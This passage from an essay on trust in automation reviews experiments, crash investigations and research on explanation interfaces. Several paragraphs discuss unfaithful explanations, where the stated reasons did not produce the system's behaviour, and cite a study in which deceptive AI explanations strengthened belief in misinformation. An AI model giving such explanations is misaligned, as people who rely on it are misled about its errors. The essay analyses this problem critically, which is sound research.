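Of the drivers who used Display B, 29 hit the barrier, compared with 12 who used the other display. If the displays were equally safe, a gap this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. But the manufacturer is worried about overtrust, so if it went by the ratings it would choose Display B, because the drivers who used it are more suspicious of the car.

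The drivers' ratings may still be honest. The tired driver relied on a car he distrusted, and Kohn and colleagues note that a high workload can also lead people to rely on a system they distrust. Drivers with Display B may have been reading about the car's limits instead of looking at the barrier.

A safety engineer choosing between the displays needs the reliance data, because a driver who distrusts the car but fails to take over will still crash. But the engineer has to judge that behaviour against what each situation required, because a simple count of takeovers would give a high score to a display that made drivers grab the wheel at every bend. Even if all 100 drivers had taken over at the barrier, the failure rate could still be up to about 3 per cent by the rule of three. Drivers might also behave differently on a real road, because people in a simulator know that they cannot be hurt.

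The ratings help the engineer decide how to improve Display B. They show that its drivers hit the barrier for some reason other than a high opinion of the car, so more warnings about the car's limits would probably not help. Eye tracking could show whether the drivers were reading the display's messages at the time. If they were, the engineer should shorten the messages and test the display again.

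## Too much and too little reliance in experiments and crashes

Researchers have staged laboratory failures comparable to the hypothetical barrier crashes, and accident investigators have studied real ones. Experimenters know what is wrong with the machine because they caused it, while investigators have to work backwards from a crash, which makes it tempting to conclude that the operator trusted the machine too much.

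### A milk plant with a faulty pump

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, asked people to run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. A pump sent raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk that came out too cool went round again, and milk that came out too hot was wasted. Operators controlled the heater by hand, but could set the pump's rate themselves or leave it to an automatic controller.

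The pump could deliver the wrong amount of milk, its display could show the wrong rate, or both. The pump and the display could each be accurate, have a constant error that an operator could learn to allow for, or have a variable error, which made nine conditions. Operators rated their trust after each run.

Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced the operators' trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. They used automation they trusted and took manual control of what they distrusted. The less they trusted the automation, the more they monitored it. An error in one function of the pump also lowered trust in its other function, but not in separate automatic components. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was specific to a component but not to a function.

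Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and ran the experiment again with students in Japan. Her constant fault made the pump deliver 10 per cent more than the operator requested. Her variable fault added random errors with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. If an operator asked for 20 litres a second, the constant fault gave 22, while the variable fault usually gave between 19.2 and 20.8. These are some of her results for nine operators:

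| Pump | Display | Average trust, out of 100 | Time on automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 83.8 | 64.4% |
| Accurate | Variable error | 74.7 | 63.4% |
| Constant error | Accurate | 80.2 | 67.8% |
| Constant error | Variable error | 72.8 | 62.9% |
| Variable error | Variable error | 77.4 | 64.0% |

Variable errors in the display lowered operators' trust, while errors in the pump made no clear difference. Yet the plant scored worst when the pump had a constant error. The operators apparently judged the pump more by the display than by its effect on the milk.

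The participants' reliance hardly changed. Across the nine conditions, they left the pump on automatic for between 60 and 68 per cent of the time, and the highest figure came from a condition in which the pump was delivering too much. Three of the nine participants used only manual control and three used only the automatic controller. The correlation between trust and time on automatic was 0.31, so trust accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in use, whereas Muir and Moray had found a high correlation.

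The two experiments also differed in how much people used the automation. Muir and Moray's operators, six male engineering students, left the pump on automatic only 12 per cent of the time. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the original experiment in the 1980s. But when she repeated the experiment with a group of engineering students, half of them women, the figure was 27 per cent. The period can't be the whole explanation, and in groups this small, a few people who pick one mode and stay with it can change the average a lot.

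### Following a robot that had just failed

The pump operators had time to think and could take over whenever they liked. Robinette and colleagues (2016) gave people a more urgent choice in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. Each participant first followed a robot to a meeting room, and for half of them the robot guided badly. Then a fire alarm sounded, artificial smoke filled the corridor, and the robot pointed to an exit.

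All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it fail. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that his team had expected only some people to trust the robot. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the door they had entered through.

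The result can't show that the robot's failure had no effect on trust. Everyone in both groups followed the robot, so the experiment couldn't reveal any difference between them. Even if a fifth of people who had seen such a failure would refuse to follow, about one in twenty samples of 13 people would contain no refusals.

It is also unclear whether the participants trusted the robot. They knew they were in a study, and a robot that turns up twice looks like part of the procedure. Some may have followed it because they thought the researchers wanted them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. Others may have assumed, correctly, that a university would not put them in danger, in which case they trusted the researchers rather than the robot.

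People in an unfamiliar, smoke-filled building also have few alternatives. The participants could have gone back the way they came, but they could not tell whether the fire was in that direction. The follow-up partly addresses this objection, because a familiar door is plainly better than a dark room, but it does not address the objection about demand effects. Researchers could test both objections by replacing the robot with an illuminated arrow for some participants. If just as many people followed the arrow, the experiment would have shown how people behave in a staged fire but little about robots.

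Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. No robot works perfectly, so designers have to build robots that can detect their own failures and signal them clearly.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving software was controlling the car, a Volvo. A safety driver sat behind the wheel and, according to Fortune (2019), was watching a video on a mobile device.

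The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, as Smart Cities Dive reported, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or "other". Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. According to *Blind Spot*, a newsletter's account of the crash, the software discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. It identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

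Even then, the car did not brake hard. Uber had disabled the software's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, and Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The car alerted the safety driver about 0.2 seconds before impact, and at 40 miles per hour it covered less than four metres in that time. No driver could have reacted that quickly, so the woman's safety depended on the safety driver seeing her without a warning.

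The NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its safety drivers ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against complacency, and traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Other factors were the pedestrian crossing while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, according to Fortune.

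The safety driver may have looked away because she believed the car could manage without her, which would be overtrust. She may instead have known that it made mistakes but been too bored to keep watching, or she may have stopped thinking about the risk. The recordings would look the same in each case. Fatigue from that one drive is not an obvious explanation, because she had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, less than the half-hour that Bainbridge gave as the limit of effective visual attention.

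Uber's decisions explain more of the crash. The company gave one safety driver a monotonous job, did not check effectively whether she was doing it, and removed the emergency braking that might have compensated when she wasn't. Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, a car with that software would have saved the pedestrian, whatever the safety driver believed about the car.

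### A hands-free car in San Antonio

The safety driver in Tempe was an employee testing a prototype, but a later crash involved a private driver using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance. At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, the driver's Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 miles per hour, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact. The Honda's driver died. Moments earlier, the driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Mach-E had avoided the Honda by changing lanes quickly.

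The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers this crash and another in Philadelphia eight days later. In San Antonio, investigators found that the infotainment screen had distracted the driver, probably because of the navigation system. The driver repeatedly looked away from the road, glancing back only briefly.

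Ford's driver-monitoring camera was supposed to prevent this. It gave an alert when a driver looked away from the road for more than five continuous seconds, but a brief glance back reset the timer. If half a second was enough to reset it, a driver who looked away for four and a half seconds at a time could spend 90 per cent of the journey looking elsewhere without an alert. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the car would travel about 150 metres each time the driver looked away.

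The car was also unlikely to stop itself. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 miles per hour, because at long range the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, had no such speed limit, but it required high confidence from the radar and camera together. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect such systems to reach that level when approaching a stopped car at high speed in the dark.

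The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction "stemming from overreliance on the vehicle's hands-free partial automation system". It named the Honda's position and the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as contributing factors. The Honda's driver had been drinking and may have stopped in the lane for that reason.

The NTSB's explanation is close to circular. The agency counted the driver's failure to monitor the system as overreliance, then used overreliance to explain that failure. Drivers of ordinary cars also look at navigation screens, so to show that the automation made the difference, investigators would need other evidence, such as how often this driver looked away when steering by hand.

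Overtrust could still explain the crash, because the driver might have wrongly believed that BlueCruise would brake for a stopped car at that speed. The system can slow for a stopped car that it detects, but only below 65 miles per hour. A driver who had seen it do this in slow traffic could reasonably expect the same on a fast road, and Ford did not mention the limit in the owner's manual. Better information might have helped if the driver was counting on the car to brake, but not if the driver was just looking at the map.

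The Philadelphia crash shows how broadly the term "overreliance" can be applied. The driver had drunk alcohol, may also have been affected by cannabis, was probably using a phone, and was travelling at 72 miles per hour through roadworks with a limit of 45. Two people died. The NTSB again named overreliance in the probable cause, although a drunk driver may fail to respond to a stopped car even without automation. Ford's camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held up in front of it, and BlueCruise allowed the car to exceed the limit by 27 miles per hour. Ford could correct both problems without knowing what its customers believe about the system.

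### Too little reliance

Undertrust is harder to find in accident records. If a driver switches off automatic emergency braking and then hits the car in front, the crash looks like any other in which someone braked too late. The Mach-E's driver could switch this system off after starting the car and still use BlueCruise. The NTSB has recommended that Ford require it to be on. Unless cars record that setting, nobody can count the crashes the system would have prevented in cars whose owners had turned it off.

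Needless takeovers leave even less evidence. Kraus and colleagues point out that a driver who distrusts an automated car will keep control even when the car would drive more safely. Most such takeovers probably do no harm, since a competent driver can steer safely along a clear road. They become dangerous when the car is better placed to act, for example when it has started to brake for something the driver has not seen.

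In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. An automatic collision-avoidance device had told one crew to climb, while an air traffic controller told them to descend. The pilot followed the controller, and Pearson and colleagues (2016) attribute the collision partly to this decision to trust a human source over an automated one. The decision fits an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002), who found that people rejected automated aids more readily than human ones, even though they reported preferring the automated ones.

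But calling an event "undertrust" can relabel it without explaining it, just as calling it "overtrust" can. The rules at the time did not make it clear enough that pilots should follow the device when a controller contradicted it. A pilot might have thought the device was accurate and still believed he had a duty to obey the controller. In that case, more confidence in the device would not have been enough, and pilots needed a clear rule about which instruction took priority.

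False alarms are a better reason for disuse, as Parasuraman and Riley argued. Ford made its cruise control ignore stopped cars at high speed partly to avoid needless braking, which can endanger the traffic behind. The San Antonio crash shows that ignoring stopped cars is also dangerous.

### How fighter pilots came to trust an automatic pull-up

The US Air Force had a similar problem with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter aircraft and pulls it up when it detects an imminent crash. Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness from the force of a turn. A pilot who expected the system to pull up during a deliberate low pass would have good reason to want it off.

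In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) studied what made test pilots trust a system that prevents collisions with the ground. One factor was that its algorithm was free of nuisance activations. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for US Air Force fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. The pilots' trust also depended on the shape of the manoeuvre, which the designers had matched to the way a pilot would prefer to pull up. Training also helped, because it let the pilots assess the system's reliability and see it demonstrated.

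These factors closely match Lee and See's grounds for trust. The absence of nuisance activations concerns performance, and recognising the manoeuvre helps pilots understand the process. The training is important because a pilot could otherwise fly for years without seeing the system act. But this was a case study in which the factors occurred together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Test pilots are also unusually well placed to judge an aircraft. The same researchers later studied operational pilots in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (2016), partly because the system was already in real use.

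The pilots' trust seems to have been well placed. The Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*. One of the pilots saved was a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16, as Thuloweit reported in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The laboratory states that flights into terrain account for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of them. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

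Technical limits, as well as distrust, delayed the system's adoption. According to NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems*, a page by the Dutch aerospace research centre, a prototype worked in the mid-1980s, but data storage was not yet good enough for operational aircraft. Nearly 30 years passed before the Air Force fitted the system to much of its fighter fleet. The prospect of saving money by reducing accidents finally persuaded the Pentagon.

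Car makers can copy only part of this. The ground does not move, and an aircraft can carry a map of it, so engineers could make both false activations and missed collisions rare. A car on a motorway has to use radar and camera data to distinguish between a bridge and a stopped vehicle in the distance. Drivers also get no course in which an instructor demonstrates the car's emergency braking.

### Attention and trust over time

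Trust often rises with use. In the pasteurisation plant, Jieun Lee's operators gave an accurate pump higher ratings on the fourth run than on the first, averaged across the three states of its display. Muir and Moray's operators, however, changed their trust very little with experience. Muir and Moray also found that people monitored automation less when they trusted it more, so a driver's attention might decline over months of use if trust kept rising, but a few laboratory sessions can't establish whether this happens.

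Crash investigations can't establish habituation either. The NTSB examined two drivers who had stopped paying attention, not the many others who may have kept watching. To measure habituation, researchers would have to record drivers' glances starting in their first week with the system and compare them with the same drivers' glances when steering by hand. Otherwise they could not separate an effect of long use from the habits of people who look at their phones in any car.

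The NTSB's recommendations do not depend on settling this question. The agency wants Ford's cameras to detect short distractions that add up over time, whether they come from habit, boredom or a difficult route.

According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, experiments have repeatedly found that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. In one of the earliest, from 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a pasteurisation plant for 50 trials and introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Jieun Lee recounts that trust dropped and then partly recovered, even when the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level. In later driving studies, trust recovered fully. Kraus and colleagues found that a request to take over lowered drivers' trust only briefly, and that trust then resumed rising as the car drove without error.

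The difference may lie in what the failure meant, since a takeover request shows that the car has detected its limits, while a faulty pump is simply broken. Jieun Lee compared system malfunctions with failures caused by the system's limitations in a driving simulator experiment. She concluded that the type of failure mattered less to drivers than how dangerous it was.

Losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly can look like an overreaction, but it is often what the evidence supports. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her car is a bad one. A good car fails on one trip in 1,000 and a bad car on one in 50, so a failure is 20 times as likely in a bad car. After a single failure, she should put the chance that hers is bad at 69 per cent:

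(0.1 × 0.02) ÷ (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.69

She learns much less from a successful trip, because both kinds of car nearly always succeed. She would need about 156 trips without a failure to bring her estimate back down to 10 per cent, so it would not be a mistake for her to distrust the car for a few months.

This also shows the limits of restoring trust through reassurance. A friendly apology that brings her trust back in a week leaves her worse off if the car is still faulty. Once the manufacturer has found and corrected the cause, the old failure is weak evidence about the car, and she can reasonably trust it again much sooner than she otherwise could. But she has to know what went wrong and have some reason to believe that the repair worked.

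## How an explanation could calibrate reliance

A driver benefits more from a warning that the car is in difficulty than from an explanation after it fails. Designers try to provide both through an explanation interface, which is a display, voice or text that reports what the system is doing, why, what it will do next or how sure it is.

Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, sort explanations partly by the question a person might ask. The person may want to know what the car is doing, why it did one thing, why it didn't do another, or what it would do if circumstances changed. An operator also needs to know what comes next and how sure the system is. A car approaching roadworks might give these messages:

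| Question | Possible message | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the car doing? | "Slowing to 60." | Compare it with the traffic |
| Why? | "Slowing because cones close the right lane." | Check that the car has detected the right thing |
| What comes next? | "Moving to the left lane in 200 metres." | Take over before the manoeuvre |
| How sure is it? | "Lane position uncertain." | Decide whether to watch more closely |
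| What would have changed its choice? | "Without the cones, speed would have stayed at 100." | Learn what the car responds to |

Omeiza and colleagues class "what" messages as non-causal because they give no reasons. Such a message can still be useful. A driver who reads that the car is about to move left and sees a van there knows enough to take over.

Of 20 representative works that Omeiza and colleagues tabulated, 19 explained why a vehicle or robot acted as it did, and only two explained why it had not done something else. Twelve of the 20 based their designs on the researchers' own experience, without a user study.

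### From explanation to takeover

The argument for explanation interfaces is that they will lead operators to rely on the car when it is going to succeed and step in when it isn't. For that to happen, five things have to be true:

1. The explanation is faithful, which means that it reports what actually produced the car's behaviour.
2. It differs between cases where the car will succeed and cases where it will fail.
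3. The operator notices it and understands it in time.
4. The operator's trust changes accordingly.
5. The operator's reliance follows.

Small losses at each step add up. If each step worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only 59 per cent of the time.

An interface can sometimes skip a step. A roadworks warning that comes from a map doesn't describe the car's reasoning, so it can't be faithful or unfaithful to it, but it may still be accurate. An operator can also follow the rule "Watch whenever the warning sounds" without changing her opinion of the car. But an interface that gives the car's reasons needs to be faithful, because a false reason can make a failure look like good driving.

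### Reasons the car did not use

In some early systems, one model drove and another wrote the explanation. Omeiza and colleagues describe a system by Kim and others in which a neural network turned camera images into commands to accelerate or change course. A second model, trained on driving videos that people had annotated with explanations, then produced a sentence about the car's actions and a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most.

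A model trained in this way learns what a person would plausibly write about a scene. Omeiza and colleagues point out that most driving datasets contain video of the road but nothing about the vehicle's internal state, so explanations learned from them may not reflect why the car acted as it did. For example, if the driving network misses a pedestrian but brakes for a nearby shadow, the explanation model may recognise the pedestrian in the same video and produce "Braking for a pedestrian". The driver would then trust the car more, even though it had failed to detect the pedestrian.

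Many driving models of 2025 and 2026 use one network to plan the path and write the explanation. Developers take a model that already connects images with language and train it to produce a few lines of text about the scene, often called a reasoning trace, along with a planned path for the next few seconds. The text can't have influenced the path if the model writes it afterward. If the text comes first, the path may depend on it, but the model could still plan from the camera images alone.

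One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to edit the scene and see whether the car acts differently. Suppose a model's explanations attribute the braking to a pedestrian in 100 simulated scenes, and a researcher erases the pedestrian from each. If the car still brakes in 40 of them, the pedestrian was not necessary for the braking in those scenes. Some of the 40 explanations may still be faithful, because a car can have two good reasons to stop, such as a pedestrian and a red light. The researcher should therefore choose scenes with only one reason to stop.

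Another method is to edit the model's text before it plans its path, for example by replacing "pedestrian ahead" with "road clear". If the path stays the same, the model was probably not using its text to plan. A simpler check is to look for contradictions between the text and the path, such as a car accelerating after the model wrote that the car would give way. Researchers can do this for every trip, but it misses any false reason that fits the action, such as the one in the shadow example.

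Heatmaps raise the same problem. The survey describes a dispute over attention maps, which show which parts of an input a network weighted most heavily. Jain and Wallace concluded from experiments that these maps are not explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation. Omeiza and colleagues accept that the maps are ineffective in some cases but still consider them useful.

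A faithful explanation accurately shows what the car is acting on, but it can still be wrong about the road. If the car's sensors miss a barrier, a faithful display shows a clear lane, and a driver who can see the barrier knows that she has to take over. If a separate model added the barrier to the display, she would have no sign that the car had missed it.

### When no warning is not good news

The motorway operator who monitored her car only in roadworks had to know where the roadworks were. Suppose she instead depends on the car to warn her of them. As before, a tenth of stretches have roadworks, and the car fails on 5 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the rest. The burden of monitoring is 2 units, and the harm from an uncaught failure is 1,000.

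The warning sounds for 80 per cent of roadworks and 5 per cent of ordinary stretches. The table shows her average cost per stretch if she monitors only when warned, both with this warning and with a better one that sounds for 95 per cent of roadworks.

| Source of cost | Warning flags 80% of roadworks | Warning flags 95% of roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after correct warnings | 0.1 × 0.80 × 2 = 0.160 | 0.1 × 0.95 × 2 = 0.190 |
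| Monitoring after false warnings | 0.9 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.090 | 0.9 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.090 |
| Failures in roadworks without a warning | 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 1.000 | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.250 |
| Failures elsewhere without a warning | 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.855 | 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.855 |
| Total | 2.105 | 1.385 |

With the weaker warning, she does worse than if she ignored it and always monitored. With the better one, she saves almost a third of that cost. If *d* is the share of roadworks that the warning flags, and false warnings stay at 5 per cent, the total is

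5.945 − 4.8*d*

This equals 2.0, the cost of always monitoring, when *d* is about 0.82. So if the operator stops watching whenever the warning system gives no alert, a system that flags less than about 82 per cent of roadworks is worse than having no warning system.

A warning system can detect most of the danger and still give the operator no good reason to stop watching when it is silent. When the weaker warning is silent, the chance of failure is still 0.21 per cent, just above her threshold of 0.2 per cent, so she should keep watching. When the better warning is silent, the chance falls to 0.13 per cent, and she can reasonably stop.

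False warnings matter less than missed roadworks in this calculation. Flagging one more percentage point of roadworks lowers the operator's cost by 0.048 units, while one more point of false warnings raises it by 0.009, so a designer could accept five extra points of false warnings to gain one point of detection. But this assumes that the operator obeys every warning, and about a third of the better system's warnings are already false. If she began ignoring one warning in five, her cost would rise from 1.385 to 2.288, and she would again do better to watch all the time.

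The calculation also assumes that the car is no more likely to fail in the roadworks it misses than in those it flags. That may be too generous, because low sun could stop the camera from seeing both the warning sign and the cones. If the better warning still flags 95 per cent of roadworks, but half of the car's failures in roadworks happen in the other 5 per cent, the total would be 3.635. The alarm on the *Royal Majesty* had a similar weakness, because it compared two positions that came from the same faulty source.

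A designer should therefore test whether a warning predicts the car's failures, as well as whether it detects roadworks. An experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) shows how. An AI classified 50 beer reviews as positive or negative and made eight mistakes. When the researchers split the reviews into two halves by the AI's confidence, seven of the eight mistakes were in the less confident half.

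Low confidence would thus have flagged 88 per cent of the AI's mistakes, along with 43 per cent of its correct answers. It would be a poor warning for a driver, who would hear it constantly, but it does separate correct answers from wrong ones to some extent.

The reasons the participants saw were less informative. In a harder task with questions from a law school admission test, the researchers gave a short argument for the AI's answer. They took the arguments for correct answers from a preparation book and wrote those for incorrect answers themselves, in the same tone and at about the same length. Participants could not tell from an argument's style whether the answer was right, so they had to work through its logic, which is much the same work as answering the question.

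### Making it cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people check an AI when the benefit is worth the effort. On this view, many explanations failed to reduce overreliance because checking them was about as hard as doing the task.

Researchers tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, and a simulated AI suggested an answer that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the path to it highlighted, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

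In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how many wrong suggestions people accepted. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer. Both results fit the theory, because a person can solve a small maze about as easily as follow a line through it, but in a large maze, following the line is much easier than searching for a route.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers wrote the path out as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. When the highlighting turned blue after the path crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw this version, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 18 per cent.

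People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. Overreliance in these experiments was therefore at least partly a choice about effort. Designers may be able to reduce it by making checking easier, but drivers rarely get a reward for checking a car that turns out to be right.

Fok and Weld likewise argue that an explanation helps when it lets a person verify the answer. They compare this to computer science problems whose solutions may take impractically long to find but are quick to check. The maze path allows this kind of check, as does a sentence from a trusted source that contains the answer to a factual question. Highlighting the words that influenced an AI's verdict on a review does not, because the reader still has to decide whether the verdict is right.

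By this standard, a driver gains most from explanations of things she cannot easily see for herself. She can see at a glance that the car is in its lane, so a message confirming this saves her no effort. She cannot see whether the car has detected a cyclist, but a display that outlined every detected road user would let her check. A missing outline would reveal the car's error, as the path through the wall did, although it would be harder to notice than a blue line.

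Explanations in the maze experiments also had advantages that they may not have in a car. The researchers drew every path themselves, so each was accurate, and every mistake visibly broke a rule that the participants knew. A car's planned path may look normal on the display and still be wrong because of something the sensors missed.

Drivers have less time, too. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent around 17 seconds on each review and about a minute on each law school question. A car at 110 km/h travels more than 500 metres in 17 seconds. In Tempe, the Uber car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit her, so to be useful, any explanation would have had to be clear to the safety driver almost at once.

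### Explanations with nothing in them

If people changed their trust because of what an explanation contained, an empty explanation should have no effect. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 per cent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent if she said she had to make copies, which explained nothing.

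In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten got no explanations, and ten got real ones, which described how the app calculated its recommendations and how certain they were. The other ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

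Two of the ten people who got no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who got empty explanations and all ten who got real ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch against the mother's wishes, nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

These numbers are small. If explanations had no effect on the choice of lunch, a split of four to none between two groups of ten would still arise about one time in eleven, and Eiband and colleagues reported their results only descriptively. All the participants had a background in IT. Choosing someone's lunch also involves little risk. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) recounts a proposal by Langer and colleagues that people consider the content of a reason carefully only when something prompts them to. A driver about to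 let a car steer through roadworks has more cause to consider a reason carefully than someone planning a meal.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the opposite with a different task. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, people judged whether Eurovision Song Contest songs were winners or losers. Some participants saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but were not faithful to the AI. Fewer of them followed the AI than of those who saw no explanations, and people generally preferred their own intuitions. Most people have opinions about songs, so a reason they disagree with may put them off. They probably have fewer opinions about how a diet app should count calories.

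Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, nevertheless found a moderate positive correlation across 90 studies between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Miller's objection to judging explanations by trust ratings applies here too, because the correlation does not show whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports an experiment in which people's scores on a trust questionnaire rose when they received an explanation, whether as rules, a picture or ordinary language. Their scores for general propensity to trust also rose. An explanation of one system should hardly change a person's disposition towards automation, so some of the increase may just reflect a more favourable mood when answering, and an empty explanation might have had the same effect.

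Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones, as medical researchers compare a drug with a placebo. Comparing an explanation only with no explanation can't show whether the explanation's content mattered.

Explanations can also make people trust a system less than its accuracy warrants. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, gave people an image classifier whose explanations did or did not make sense to humans. People who saw the less meaningful explanations significantly underestimated the system's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it. A car that drives well using features that people find strange could lose trust in the same way. Its designers might then be tempted to replace its faithful explanations with more familiar ones.

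This temptation makes faithfulness more important. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that explanations from a deceptive system can strengthen people's belief in misinformation. Something similar could happen without any intent to deceive if a car maker chooses explanations because customers like them.

### What explanations add to advice

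Bansal and colleagues measured what people did, with about 100 people in each condition for each kind of task. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation were right 88 per cent of the time, so the explanation did not improve accuracy.

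The average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the law school questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

The researchers also designed an adaptive explanation. It gave reasons for one answer when the AI was confident, and for the two most likely answers when it wasn't. People agreed with the AI less often when it was less confident, so their reliance changed as it should. But their overall accuracy was not significantly better than with the confidence score alone. People still had to solve the doubtful cases themselves and spot the rare mistakes that the AI made confidently.

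A single experiment's result could depend on the tasks it used. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. Compared with no help, AI advice with explanations improved performance by about half a standard deviation. Compared with AI advice alone, explanations improved it by only 0.09 standard deviations, in studies with 7,706 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who sees advice with explanations would outperform a random person who sees only the advice about 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no effect.

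Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear methods of assigning people to groups. The effect was 0.28 standard deviations in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. These averages measure accuracy, not calibration, and Haag left out other outcomes such as decision time. The effect also varied a lot between studies, so some explanations may help much more than others.

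A much larger analysis seems at first to contradict this finding. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

This comparison is with people who worked without AI, so it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can do better just by complying with an accurate system, and they don't count this as appropriate reliance. Vaccaro and colleagues present the finding about explanations as exploratory because the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors by the AI agents may have affected the results.

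They also found that in the 171 results that also measured the AI working alone, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. On average, people in these studies were not good enough at telling when to accept the AI's answer and when to use their own. An explanation that calibrated reliance should reduce this loss.

An explanation may calibrate reliance if people can find out whether the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 earlier studies and found that only ten gave participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study had 30 trials (the median) in a single session, with no practice or feedback.

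| What participants received | Number of results | People and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | 0.31 standard deviations worse |
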